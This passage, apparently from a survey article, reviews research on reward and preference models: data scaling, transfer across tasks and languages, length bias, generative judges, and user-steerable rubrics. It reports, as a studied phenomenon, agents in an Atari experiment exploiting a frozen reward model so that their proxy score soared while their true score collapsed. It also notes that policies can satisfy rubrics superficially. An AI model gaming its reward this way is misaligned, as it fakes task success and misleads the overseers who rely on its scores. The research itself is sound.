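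Dataset size may not be the only cause, because the datasets also differ in other ways. The smallest, HelpSteer2, contains careful ratings by trained annotators, UltraFeedback contains AI feedback, and the largest is a mixture that Wang and colleagues describe as high in quality. Fine-tuning on increasingly large samples of a single dataset would be a cleaner test. The Anthropic experiments did this with 500 to 5,000 pairs, and the gain also shrank as the sample grew.

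A modest gain in a preference model's accuracy can still improve the policy trained with it. Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter preference models on Alibaba's own comparisons, one of them initialized from WorldPM, and used each to train the same kind of policy. The policy trained with the WorldPM-based model scored 64.5 on the company's coding test, compared with 56.6 for the other policy, and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 73.5. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval, the two policies scored almost the same, 91.0 and 90.9.

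### One very large mixture

A developer can also train on every kind of preference at once, instead of pre-training on one kind and fine-tuning on another. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public datasets and kept 26 million. Their best model trained on those pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% on seven preference benchmarks, without fine-tuning for any of them. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%.

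It is doubtful how much of this is transfer. About 40% of the training mixture is requests for information, 33% is coding and 7.5% is mathematics, and the benchmarks test many of the same things. Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, which guards against memorised questions. But a model that judges new code well after training on many coding pairs has generalised within a task. To show transfer between tasks, a developer would have to train without the coding pairs and measure how much accuracy on code remained. *RewardUQ* did find that the Skywork models are good starting points for estimating uncertainty.

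The Skywork experiments also weaken the case for cheap data. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to a small, carefully chosen starting set did not improve the model. Yet about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The people could use search engines and AI assistants, but made the final decisions themselves. The team then used a small number of human judgements to guide the filtering of most of the 26 million pairs, relying on language models that saw similar human-checked examples and on preference models trained on the earlier labels.

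Unfiltered pairs were useless here, although raw forum votes helped WorldPM. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues began with a model that had already learned from good comparisons. WorldPM also added little once the 72-billion-parameter model had 800,000 good comparisons. Another possible reason is the difference in data. More than 99% of the Skywork pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models, whereas on Stack Exchange many readers vote on answers that other people wrote. Neither team tested these explanations against each other.

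### Learning to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, pre-train a preference model on data that contains no preferences. In their method, POLAR, one language model continues the opening of a text twice, and a second model continues it once. The preference model takes one of the first model's continuations as a reference and learns to score that model's other continuation above the second model's. This teaches it to recognise when two texts come from the same policy. The team generated 3.6 trillion tokens of such data with 184 language models, including 78 snapshots of a single model in training.

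POLAR uses human judgement only in fine-tuning, on 150,000 prompts with three ranked answers each. The best answer serves as the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst. In use, POLAR always needs a reference answer, and it scores a new answer by how close it is to that reference.

One of the paper's examples uses the question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", with "There are 3 'r's in the word 'strawberry'" as the reference answer. An identical answer scores 0.7. A correct answer in slightly different words scores −1.3, a correct answer that spells out the word first scores −6.5, and a wrong answer in the reference's wording scores −9.5. The model ranks the correct answers above the wrong one here, but it also heavily penalizes a correct answer for looking different from the reference.

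The reference explains much of POLAR's most striking result, its lead on science and engineering questions. The 1.8-billion-parameter version chose the better answer 79.8% of the time, compared with 54.8% for an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. But measuring each answer's similarity to the reference with an OpenAI embedding model gave 72.9%. Across all categories, POLAR led the Skywork model by only 74.0% to 72.4%. Before training on human rankings, POLAR averaged 66.3%, about the same as the similarity measure's 65.5%.

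Dou and colleagues isolated the effect of pre-training by training other preference models on the same 150,000 human-ranked examples without pre-training them first. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against each preference model and averaged the policy's scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Preference model used to train the policy | 1.8B version | 7B version |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
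| Human rankings, no reference answer | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference answer | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| POLAR pre-training, human rankings and reference answer | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pre-training added about 3 points with the smaller preference model and 2.4 with the larger one, beyond what the reference contributed. This is the clearest case of transfer among the newer methods, because recognising who wrote a text is a different task from judging it. Training the policy to imitate the references directly left its average at 56.4, so copying them doesn't explain the gain. The models without pre-training were competitive on preference tests and fell behind only in policy training, another case where accuracy was a poor guide to usefulness.

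All of these comparisons use the same 150,000 examples, so they don't show whether the advantage would hold with millions. POLAR also saves on labels by using a lot of computing power. Pre-training the 7-billion-parameter version took 912 high-end chips 175 hours, or about 160,000 chip-hours, while fine-tuning it on the human rankings took about 8 chip-hours. Policy training then needed a reference answer for each of 1.25 million prompts, which the team obtained from GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models.

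## Does it work on tasks, languages and writing it was not trained on?

A developer who pre-trains a preference model on forum votes can still correct it with labels from the new task. Often there are no such labels, and the developer has to use the model as it is. How well this works depends on what has changed. A model trained on comparisons of English chat answers might be used on a new task, such as checking code, or a new language, such as Turkish. It might also have to score answers in a new style, such as short plain answers when most good answers in its training data were long, or answers from a new policy, which can write things that no earlier model wrote. These changes often occur together, but researchers have mostly tested them one at a time, with very different results.

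### New tasks and harder ones

Some tasks are too hard for people to judge, so nobody can directly check a preference model's judgments on them. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) proposed using tasks that people can judge as stand-ins. They trained models on one kind of task and tested them on another, for 69 pairs of tasks. After training on easy pattern puzzles, a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters chose the right answer to much harder puzzles 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When trained on Python programming instructions instead, it got 84% on questions about US history.

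The second result looks like excellent transfer, but Clymer and colleagues call such results misleading. They found that preference models typically favour whichever answer a language model finds more probable as text. Good answers to history questions tend to be more probable than bad ones, so a model can pick them without judging whether they follow the instruction. Their main measure subtracts this effect:

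(accuracy after training on the old task − accuracy of always picking the more probable answer) / accuracy after training on the new task

If picking the more probable answer already gave 80% on the history questions, and training on history questions gave 90%, the measure would be (84 − 80)/90, or only 0.04.

The team also wrote instructions for which the natural-sounding answer is wrong. A simplified example asks for the name of a barking animal, forbids capital letters, and mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions often failed when the prompt included such a bribe. On the 15 hardest pairs of tasks, methods that use the model's internal values did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but even those methods scored close to or below chance on six of the pairs.

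These were 2023 models. RewardBench 2, from 2025, shows how unevenly newer preference models perform across tasks. Its 1,865 prompts fall into six categories, and guessing scores 25% in most of them. One category tests precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The focus category tests whether the model detects off-topic answers. The ties category covers questions with several equally good answers and has its own scoring formula. The table gives Malik and colleagues' scores for four models. The first two are ordinary scalar preference models, which return a single number, and the other two are general-purpose language models used as judges.

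| Model | Facts | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (2025) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B (2024) | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

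A model with a high average score can still do badly in one category. The leading model detects off-topic answers almost perfectly but gets a third of the cases on precise instructions wrong, even though a short program could check most of those instructions.

These scores alone don't measure transfer, because the models were trained on different data. Malik and colleagues therefore trained their own preference models on two datasets. The Skywork data helped most with safety and focus, the other dataset helped most with facts, and combining them gave the best average for every base language model. In maths, the choice of data made no clear difference, but the choice of base model did. Preference models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat those built on Llama models ten times as large. A preference model's skill on a new task may therefore come mostly from its base model rather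 than from the comparisons it was trained on.

### New languages

A good summary usually remains good in translation, so a preference model built on a multilingual language model might be able to judge text in languages it has seen no comparisons in. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested this on summaries in six languages (English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese) and on conversations in three. They trained a preference model on human judgements in one language and used it, unchanged, to improve a policy that writes in another. Native or advanced speakers then compared the policy's answers from before and after this step. In the best cases they preferred the new answers more than 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement.

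The average gain was smaller when a language model judged the summaries. Across all 30 combinations of two different languages, the summary that the foreign-language preference model scored highest out of several won 58.8% of the time. The obvious alternative, machine-translating the comparisons and training a new preference model for each language, took more work and did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

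More surprisingly, a preference model from another language sometimes produced a better policy than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a preference model can learn to overrate particular words in its own language. A policy writing in that language can exploit the error by using those words, which a policy writing in another language would seldom do. To test this, they predicted the models' scores from only the words in each summary. The words explained 65% of the variation in scores when the models judged their own language and 63% when they judged another. This difference fits the explanation but is too small to confirm it.

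The method still needs some examples in the new language, because the policy has to learn the task before anyone can improve it. When the team replaced these examples with machine translations, the summaries became much worse, partly because the translated examples were a different kind of text. The underlying language model must also understand both languages, and success with these six languages is weak evidence that the method would work for languages with much less text online. Wu and colleagues add that judgements may differ more between languages when a task depends on culture. None of the six categories in RewardBench 2 tests performance in different languages, so a developer who needs a preference model for Swahili should not rely on a high score there. A separate benchmark, M-RewardBench, does test this.

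### New styles of writing

The Anthropic and WorldPM teams suspected or found that preference models learn to favour long answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such biases override content. One of its prompts is about Schrödinger's cat. The right answer says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one is identical except that it says "entanglement". One preference model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer that only adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

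The benchmark has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, maths, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answers, except harmful answers, so a preference model can't find the right answer by recognising a stronger model's writing. Liu and colleagues produced three versions of each answer: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

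| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: long | Wrong answer: long, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right answer: long** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right answer: long, formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

A model that always picks the longer or more heavily formatted answer gets every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong. The next table shows accuracy at the three levels. The last row is for DeepSeek-R1, the judge that Xu and colleagues used.

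| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.0% | 91.3% | 78.9% |

The Skywork model had the highest average score of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than chance on the hard comparisons and got only 28.4% of the hard maths ones right. SOLAR scored much better on hard comparisons, but it did even better on those than on easy ones, so it seems to favour short, plain answers rather than ignore style. The difference between the easy and hard scores is therefore a better sign of bias than the hard score alone. This difference is 42 points for the Skywork model and 15 for DeepSeek-R1.

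DeepSeek-R1's lead over Xu and colleagues' own preference model has more than one cause. DeepSeek-R1 was ahead by 95.7% to 59.5% in maths and 87.8% to 54.2% in code, where it can work out the answer for itself. The lead shrank to 76.8% against 67.1% in general knowledge, and the two models were about equal in safety. DeepSeek-R1 is also far larger, so the comparison doesn't show that writing out a judgement is what keeps a model from being swayed by style.

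Scalar models have also improved since 2024. The newer Skywork model of the same size scores 11 points higher on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2 probably also makes fewer errors on RM-Bench, where the 2024 model got 30% of the pairs wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured a low Brier score for it on that benchmark, which would be hardly possible with that error rate.

### Answers from a new policy

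In their 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues note that learning the reward separately from the policy lets developers plug a more capable agent into the same setup when one becomes available. However, the user in that setup keeps giving feedback while the agent trains. An experiment from the same year shows what can happen when the feedback stops.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine games. In most runs, a program with access to the true game score compared short clips of play and supplied up to 6,800 labels. It supplied 500 of these at the start and the rest during training, so the preference model kept learning from the agent's latest behaviour. For each game, the team then froze the preference model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

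The new agent did not do significantly better than the first agent in any game, even though its preference model was already complete, which should have made its job easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its score from the frozen model rose dramatically while its true score collapsed. It had found behaviour that the preference model scored too highly. Human error can't explain this, because the labels came from the true score.

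During the original runs, new labels corrected such errors. Once an agent began to exploit one, people labelled clips of the behaviour, and the preference model learned that it was bad. A frozen model has learned only from the first agent's mistakes, and a second agent can make different ones. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen models, although some agents also exploited errors temporarily while labels were still arriving. The three games where training failed were the ones the team had added because they are hard to explore, so there may have been more situations that the first agent never reached.

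Developers of language models often use a frozen preference model, as in the Rufus-Air recipe. Malik and colleagues found a related weakness, a drop in results with mismatched versions of Llama. Results also fell when the preference model had learned only from Skywork's data while the policy trained on prompts from another collection. Unfamiliar writing can't be the whole problem, because benchmark scores still predicted best-of-n results with that same starting policy. Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, can move the policy far from the preference model's training data. This would also fit the Atari results, but Malik and colleagues did not test it separately.

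### Why written judgements may carry over better

A scalar preference model learns one standard from its comparisons and applies it everywhere. A generative judge can write down a new standard for each question, drawing on everything its language model has learned from text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built such a judge at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Called DeepSeek-GRM, it has 27 billion parameters and works as follows:

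1. It reads the question and one or more answers, along with general criteria such as usefulness and relevance.
2. It writes principles for this particular question and gives each a weight.
3. It writes a critique of each answer based on the principles.
4. It gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 several times, with the answers in shuffled order, and a program adds up the scores.
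6. Optionally, a second preference model rates the critiques, and only scores from the better half count.

One of the paper's examples is a programming task about a number sequence, with two answers to compare. The first answer includes an extra term, and the second is correct. In its first attempt, DeepSeek-GRM wrongly judged that both contained an error and gave each 8 points. In the next two attempts it spotted the difference and scored the answers 5 and 9, then 7 and 10. The totals are 20 and 27, so the correct answer ranks higher. The second preference model had also given the critique from the first attempt by far the lowest rating. Adding scores also allows finer distinctions, since three attempts can produce any total from 3 to 30.

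The principles help only if they are good. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles, its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons went from 76.1% to 75.9%. With principles from DeepSeek-GRM, it rose to 78.1%. DeepSeek-GRM learned to write them through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the better answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise. Without the principles, its average score over four benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

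Liu and colleagues also tested transfer between tasks, something missing for the Skywork models. They retrained DeepSeek-GRM without any of the comparisons based on a maths dataset. Its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points on RewardBench's reasoning questions, but from 78.3% to 70.4% on the difficult chat comparisons. Training on the maths comparisons had apparently made it more accurate at judging chat.

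To see whether the written form itself helps, we can compare DeepSeek-GRM with a scalar model that the team built on the same language model and trained on nearly the same comparisons. The table shows how often each chose the better of two answers. PPE is the benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, and RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Test | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM, one attempt | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 attempts, better half counted |
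|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 51.0% | 76.1% | 77.4% |
| Helpfulness (RMB) | 83.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Human preferences (PPE) | 68.3% | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| Questions with checkable answers (PPE) | 66.7% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
| Code only (PPE) | 68.8% | 50.1% | 50.8% |

The written judgements were far better on harmlessness, where the scalar model performed at about chance, and somewhat worse on everything else. This suggests only that the generative judge has fewer severe weaknesses. The comparison isn't quite even, because DeepSeek-GRM also trained on about a million general instruction examples, and an early version without them did much worse.

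On code, DeepSeek-GRM was no better than chance, and 32 attempts barely changed that. Repetition can't help when every attempt lacks the same skill, just as an ensemble can't correct errors that all its members share. Accuracy on code rose to 86.6% when the model had the correct solution for comparison. DeepSeek-R1's much better results on code in RM-Bench suggest that longer reasoning can also help.

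But longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 300 pairs from RewardBench, and it got 84.9% right, slightly less than the 86.0% the much smaller DeepSeek-GRM scored on the full benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 did very well on reasoning questions but poorly on safety, at 73.3%. Xu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on the full benchmark and measured 92.3% overall and 91.1% on safety. The two teams used different samples and probably different instructions, so a single accuracy figure for a general-purpose judge should be treated with caution.

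Written judgements also take much more computing, which Liu and colleagues say holds back their large-scale use in reinforcement learning. Running eight attempts in parallel adds little delay, but each attempt still uses computing. Most of the gain comes from the first eight attempts. The four-benchmark average rose from 67.9 with one randomly sampled attempt to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Discarding the worse critiques raised the averages for eight and 32 attempts to 72.0 and 72.8.

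When the team examined a sample of wrong verdicts, they found that the principles were mostly sound. The judge more often failed to apply them, especially when it had to count, match patterns or use expert knowledge. In one case a user had complained about wrong cryptocurrency prices. One answer admitted to having no live data, and the other listed new prices. DeepSeek-GRM had no way to look up prices, yet its critique gave the second answer credit for their accuracy. It still preferred the first answer, which the benchmark counts as a mistake, though many readers would side with the judge. (Whether a critique gives the real reason for a score is a separate problem.)

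### Does a good benchmark score mean a good policy?

Benchmarks are useful to developers mainly if they predict which preference model will produce the best results. The table shows three correlations, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no prediction.

| Benchmark | How the preference models were used | Number of preference models | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Choosing the best of 16 answers | 113 | 0.87 |
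| RM-Bench | Reinforcement learning | 4 | 0.55 |
| RewardBench | Reinforcement learning | 4 | 0.21 |

The first result is solid. Among the individual categories, maths predicted results on maths and coding tasks especially well, and facts had the highest correlation with results overall.

The other two are much weaker evidence. For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues used four preference models and tested the resulting policies on maths, code and safety. If there were no real relationship, a correlation as strong as 0.55 would still turn up about 7% of the time. They also used the hard score to predict maths and safety but the normal score to predict code because, they say, answers to coding questions vary less in style. With so few models, such a choice can easily change the result. The experiment does suggest that the hard score can help predict how much a policy will rely on length and formatting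 to win comparisons. Preference models with higher hard scores on general knowledge produced policies that relied on them less.

RewardBench 2 scores only roughly predict how well a preference model will work in reinforcement learning, and Malik and colleagues saw the same weak relationship with other benchmarks. This limits what we can conclude about how DeepSeek-GRM would perform in reinforcement learning, since Liu and colleagues tested it only on benchmarks and left that use to future work.

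Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of the highest-scoring preference model and apply it to their own language model and prompts, rather than download the preference model itself. This is sensible, but a developer who switches to a new policy may then have to train a new preference model as well.

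## Can users change what is rewarded by stating what they want?

A customer service chatbot should usually be brief, and a research assistant should usually go into detail. An ordinary preference model gives an answer the same score in both settings, so a developer who wants different scores has to collect new comparisons and train another model. With a user-tunable model, the user can instead state the wish as numbers, by setting how much each quality of an answer counts, or in words. (Some models infer the wishes from example choices, like the one in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026).)

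### Setting weights

Users can weight qualities only if the model scores each one separately. *HelpSteer* (2023) introduced a dataset of about 37,000 answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each answer, and they trained a preference model to return a score for each of the five attributes. Because the model learns from ratings rather than comparisons, its scores have no arbitrary constant added and can be compared across prompts.

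A weighted sum combines the separate scores into one. Suppose a model scores two answers for helpfulness and brevity, where brevity is 4 minus the verbosity score.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Brevity | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

A wins when helpfulness has a weight above 0.75, and B wins below that. The user can change the weight at any time without retraining the model.

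In *HelpSteer2*, however, the developers set the weights. They used 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, because this combination best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench prompts. Verbosity and complexity, on which users are most likely to differ, had no weight. Moving weight between helpfulness and correctness would have changed little, because the two ratings had a correlation of 0.94. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so its weight would make a real difference, but raters agreed less about verbosity (0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about helpfulness (0.79).

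### What weights can't express

A user who wants British spelling or no sports metaphors has no weight to adjust, because nobody rated the answers for either. Weights also can't express preferences that depend on the question. A user may want short answers in general but a full list of side effects when asking about a medicine, and a single weight for brevity applies to both.

A weighted sum also lets one quality make up for the lack of another. Suppose a false answer scores 0 for correctness and 4 for brevity, while a true one scores 4 and 1. If the two weights sum to 1, the false answer gets the higher total once brevity's weight exceeds 4/7 (about 0.57). A user who likes short answers but never wants false ones needs a separate rule, such as a veto on false answers.

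Even a user with simple wishes may disagree with the scores that the weights apply to. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, using MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. They counted an answer as the winner if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases when applied to that person's own comparisons, and in 28.8% when applied to the average of the other three people's comparisons. Any positive weights would pick the same winner, so reweighting could not have corrected these errors. A preference model trained on other people's ratings probably has the same problem.

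### Changing the policy as well as the scorer

New weights take effect immediately in best-of-n sampling, but a policy trained with the old weights still behaves as it did before. Training a separate policy for every user would solve this but take a lot of compute, so several methods make a single policy adjustable.

SteerLM, the method that *HelpSteer* was built for, conditions the policy on attribute scores. The developer uses the attribute model to score a large set of existing answers, then trains the policy to write each answer given the prompt and the answer's scores. A user can then ask for particular scores, such as a verbosity of 1. *HelpSteer* reports a 70-billion-parameter policy whose verbosity and complexity users can steer.

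The original method doesn't check whether the policy's answers have the requested scores. Wang and colleagues therefore added a step in which the policy writes ten answers to each prompt and learns most from those that fit the request. The target is

P(answer given prompt and scores) ∝ P(scores given prompt and answer) × P(answer given prompt)

where the attribute model supplies the first factor and an ordinary language model the second. But they requested only one combination of scores: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The policy's MT-Bench score rose from 7.96 to 8.28, which is evidence of better answers but not of control by users.

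In directional preference alignment, from *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024), the user states a trade-off as a direction in a space with one axis per attribute, and a single policy serves all directions. In rewarded soups (2023), the developer instead trains one policy per attribute and averages the policies' parameters in the proportions the user wants. *ORBIT* (2026) needs no training because it changes the policy's activations as it writes. All of these methods still require someone to choose the attributes in advance.

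### From fixed rules to written instructions

In principle, written instructions remove that restriction. An early step was OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024), which used a language model to check answers against safety rules, for example whether a refusal contained a brief apology. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) notes that such systems worked with a fixed list of about ten rules. DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles for each question, but users can't replace them with their own.

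*RLBFF* describes an Nvidia model that accepts any short principle, such as "clarity" or "avoidance of repetition". To train it, the team started from written feedback by more than 7,000 people. A language model turned the feedback into principles with a yes or no for each answer, and had to quote the words that supported each one. The team kept only principles on which three annotators' feedback agreed. This cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 33,000 examples with 1,414 distinct principles. The finished model reads a prompt, an answer and a principle, and gives the score

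log P(yes) − log P(no)

An answer with a 90% chance of satisfying the principle scores 2.2, and one with a 60% chance scores 0.4. The model generates only one token, so scoring takes less than a tenth of a second.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter generative judge to follow longer instructions. It reads a principle and several answers, then scores and ranks the answers. Its training data covered 150 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and the rankings in that data combined judgments from four large language models.

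They also used it to train a policy from a single written principle and 2,000 prompts, without collecting any preferences. The principle was to refuse harmful requests, accept safe ones, and offer gentle alternatives when refusing. After training, the policy rejected slightly fewer safe requests and offered alternatives in more of its refusals. It also did better than a policy trained on the same prompts with a Skywork preference model. This is direct evidence that a written principle can change a policy, though they tested only one. Training a second policy on a conflicting principle would have been a stronger test of whether users can control the policy.

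The Nvidia team also trained a policy, and its win rate on a harder version of Arena-Hard rose from 44.0% to 55.6%. A policy trained with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model reached 47.5%. The result suggests that explicit principles make a better general reward. But the experiment didn't test whether a user can redirect the policy, because the principles came from the training data, one for each example, and the policy never saw them.

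### How a rubric becomes a score

A developer can combine several criteria in a rubric and write a new rubric for each prompt, so that each criterion counts only where it is relevant. Here is an invented rubric for the question about gold and silver necklaces. Answer A is long, B is short, and C is short but claims that silver never tarnishes.

| Rubric item | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
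| Makes no false claims | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Explains at least two factors to consider | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Uses at most 100 words | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| **Score** | | **0.8** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

An answer's score is the total weight of the items it satisfies, divided by the total weight of all items. If a user who wants brevity swaps the last two weights, B rises to 0.8 and A falls to 0.6, which ties it with the false answer, C. Making the first item a veto would reduce C to zero and leave the others unchanged. A stricter rule rewards only answers that satisfy every item, but here all three would get zero and the policy would learn nothing from them.

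*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based preference models, describes all three rules and a holistic method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. According to the survey, Gunjal and colleagues found in *Rubrics as Rewards* that the holistic method worked better than adding up the items. The judge can consider how the criteria interact, but the user can no longer see or set exactly how much each one counts. The survey also warns that a policy can overoptimise a fixed rubric by learning to satisfy it superficially, and that rewriting rubrics during training to prevent this makes training more complex and less stable.

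Judges don't always apply the items as written, either. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one item can depend on which other items it assesses at the same time. Adding an item about tone might therefore change the verdict on accuracy. Judging each item separately avoids this, but takes more computation as the number of items grows. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found that renumbering a rubric's levels affected judges' scores even when the descriptions stayed the same.

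How users word a request also matters. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges came closest to human raters when a rubric level described something visible in the text. They did worse when the level's meaning seemed to depend on the raters' unstated conventions, such as what counts as good writing for a language learner. A user who wants short answers is therefore safer asking for at most 100 words than for something "not too long for a beginner".

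### Do the models follow the instruction?

High accuracy on a benchmark of stated principles is weak evidence that a preference model follows them, because a generally good answer often satisfies the principle anyway. On Nvidia's PrincipleBench, the model that was given the principles scored 91.6%, while a Bradley-Terry model that wasn't given them scored 89.5%. The benchmark tests qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as accuracy and relevance.

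The principles mattered more on RABench, the test from *RewardAnything*, which uses 50 principles that weren't in the training data. The judge ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly. A version trained and tested without principles still ranked 67.4% correctly, even though it had no information about what the user wanted. The same four language models produced the training and test rankings, so the judge may have done well partly because it learned how those models interpret principles, although people did check the test rankings.

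The two projects' results differ on whether written reasoning helps. The accuracy of the *RewardAnything* judge fell to 73.9% without written reasoning. But Nvidia's reasoning version scored 83.8% on PrincipleBench, well below the one-token version. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness because their earlier training rewarded little else.

A stricter test reverses the user's stated preference and checks whether the model's ranking reverses too. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built such a test with GPT-4 Turbo in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other economics. Each answer is better under one of two criteria, so a model that ignores the criteria scores 50%. In a second version, the model reads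 a scenario instead of a criterion, such as a student preparing for a business competition, and must infer what that person needs.

| Model | No instruction | Criterion stated | Scenario described |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral preference model, 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

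Even ordinary preference models followed most of the stated criteria. The last row overstates what training can achieve, because the training and test examples came from the same process, which made the right choice easy to see. On a separate dataset, the same training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

Real users have many wishes, most of them irrelevant to any given question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find the relevant ones. Each of its 288 user profiles combined about 200 value statements, based on answers to the World Values Survey, with four style preferences. Models were given a profile and had to choose between two answers that differed in values, style or both. The best of six models chose correctly about 75% of the time with the full profile, compared with more than 99% when the prompt contained only the relevant traits.

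The test's design explains part of this gap. It includes only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time when given the relevant traits, and GPT-4.1 wasn't one of the six models tested with full profiles. A fairer comparison would test the same model with the relevant traits and with the full profile, without filtering the conversations this way. But 75% is still a poor result, since the profile always contained the necessary information. A developer may do better by selecting the relevant traits first and giving only those to the model.

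*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with a similar top score, pairs answers that satisfy a user's personal criteria with answers written to avoid them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 75.9% in its best category. The main comparison left out users' profiles because adding them in raw form made standard preference models less accurate. Unlike the earlier benchmark, it therefore measures how far general taste overlaps with personal wishes.

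### When the models' defaults win

Pitis and colleagues also instructed models to prefer bad answers, which conflicts with almost everything the models have learned. They used 1,000 real comparisons by chat users, where a model that followed the instruction would usually prefer the answer the user rejected. UltraRM's agreement with the users fell only from 77.1% to 71.9%, so the instruction had little effect on it. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72.0% to 39.3%. Hardly anyone wants bad answers, but the test shows how strongly a model's defaults can outweigh an explicit request.

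A model's defaults can also override more ordinary preferences. Without a profile, most of the models in *EVALUESTEER* favoured secular values and long, formal answers. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, all six models chose the one that matched the style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points, unless the prompt specified which mattered more. The profiles contained far more statements about values than about style, but the models still favoured style when the researchers gave them four of each.

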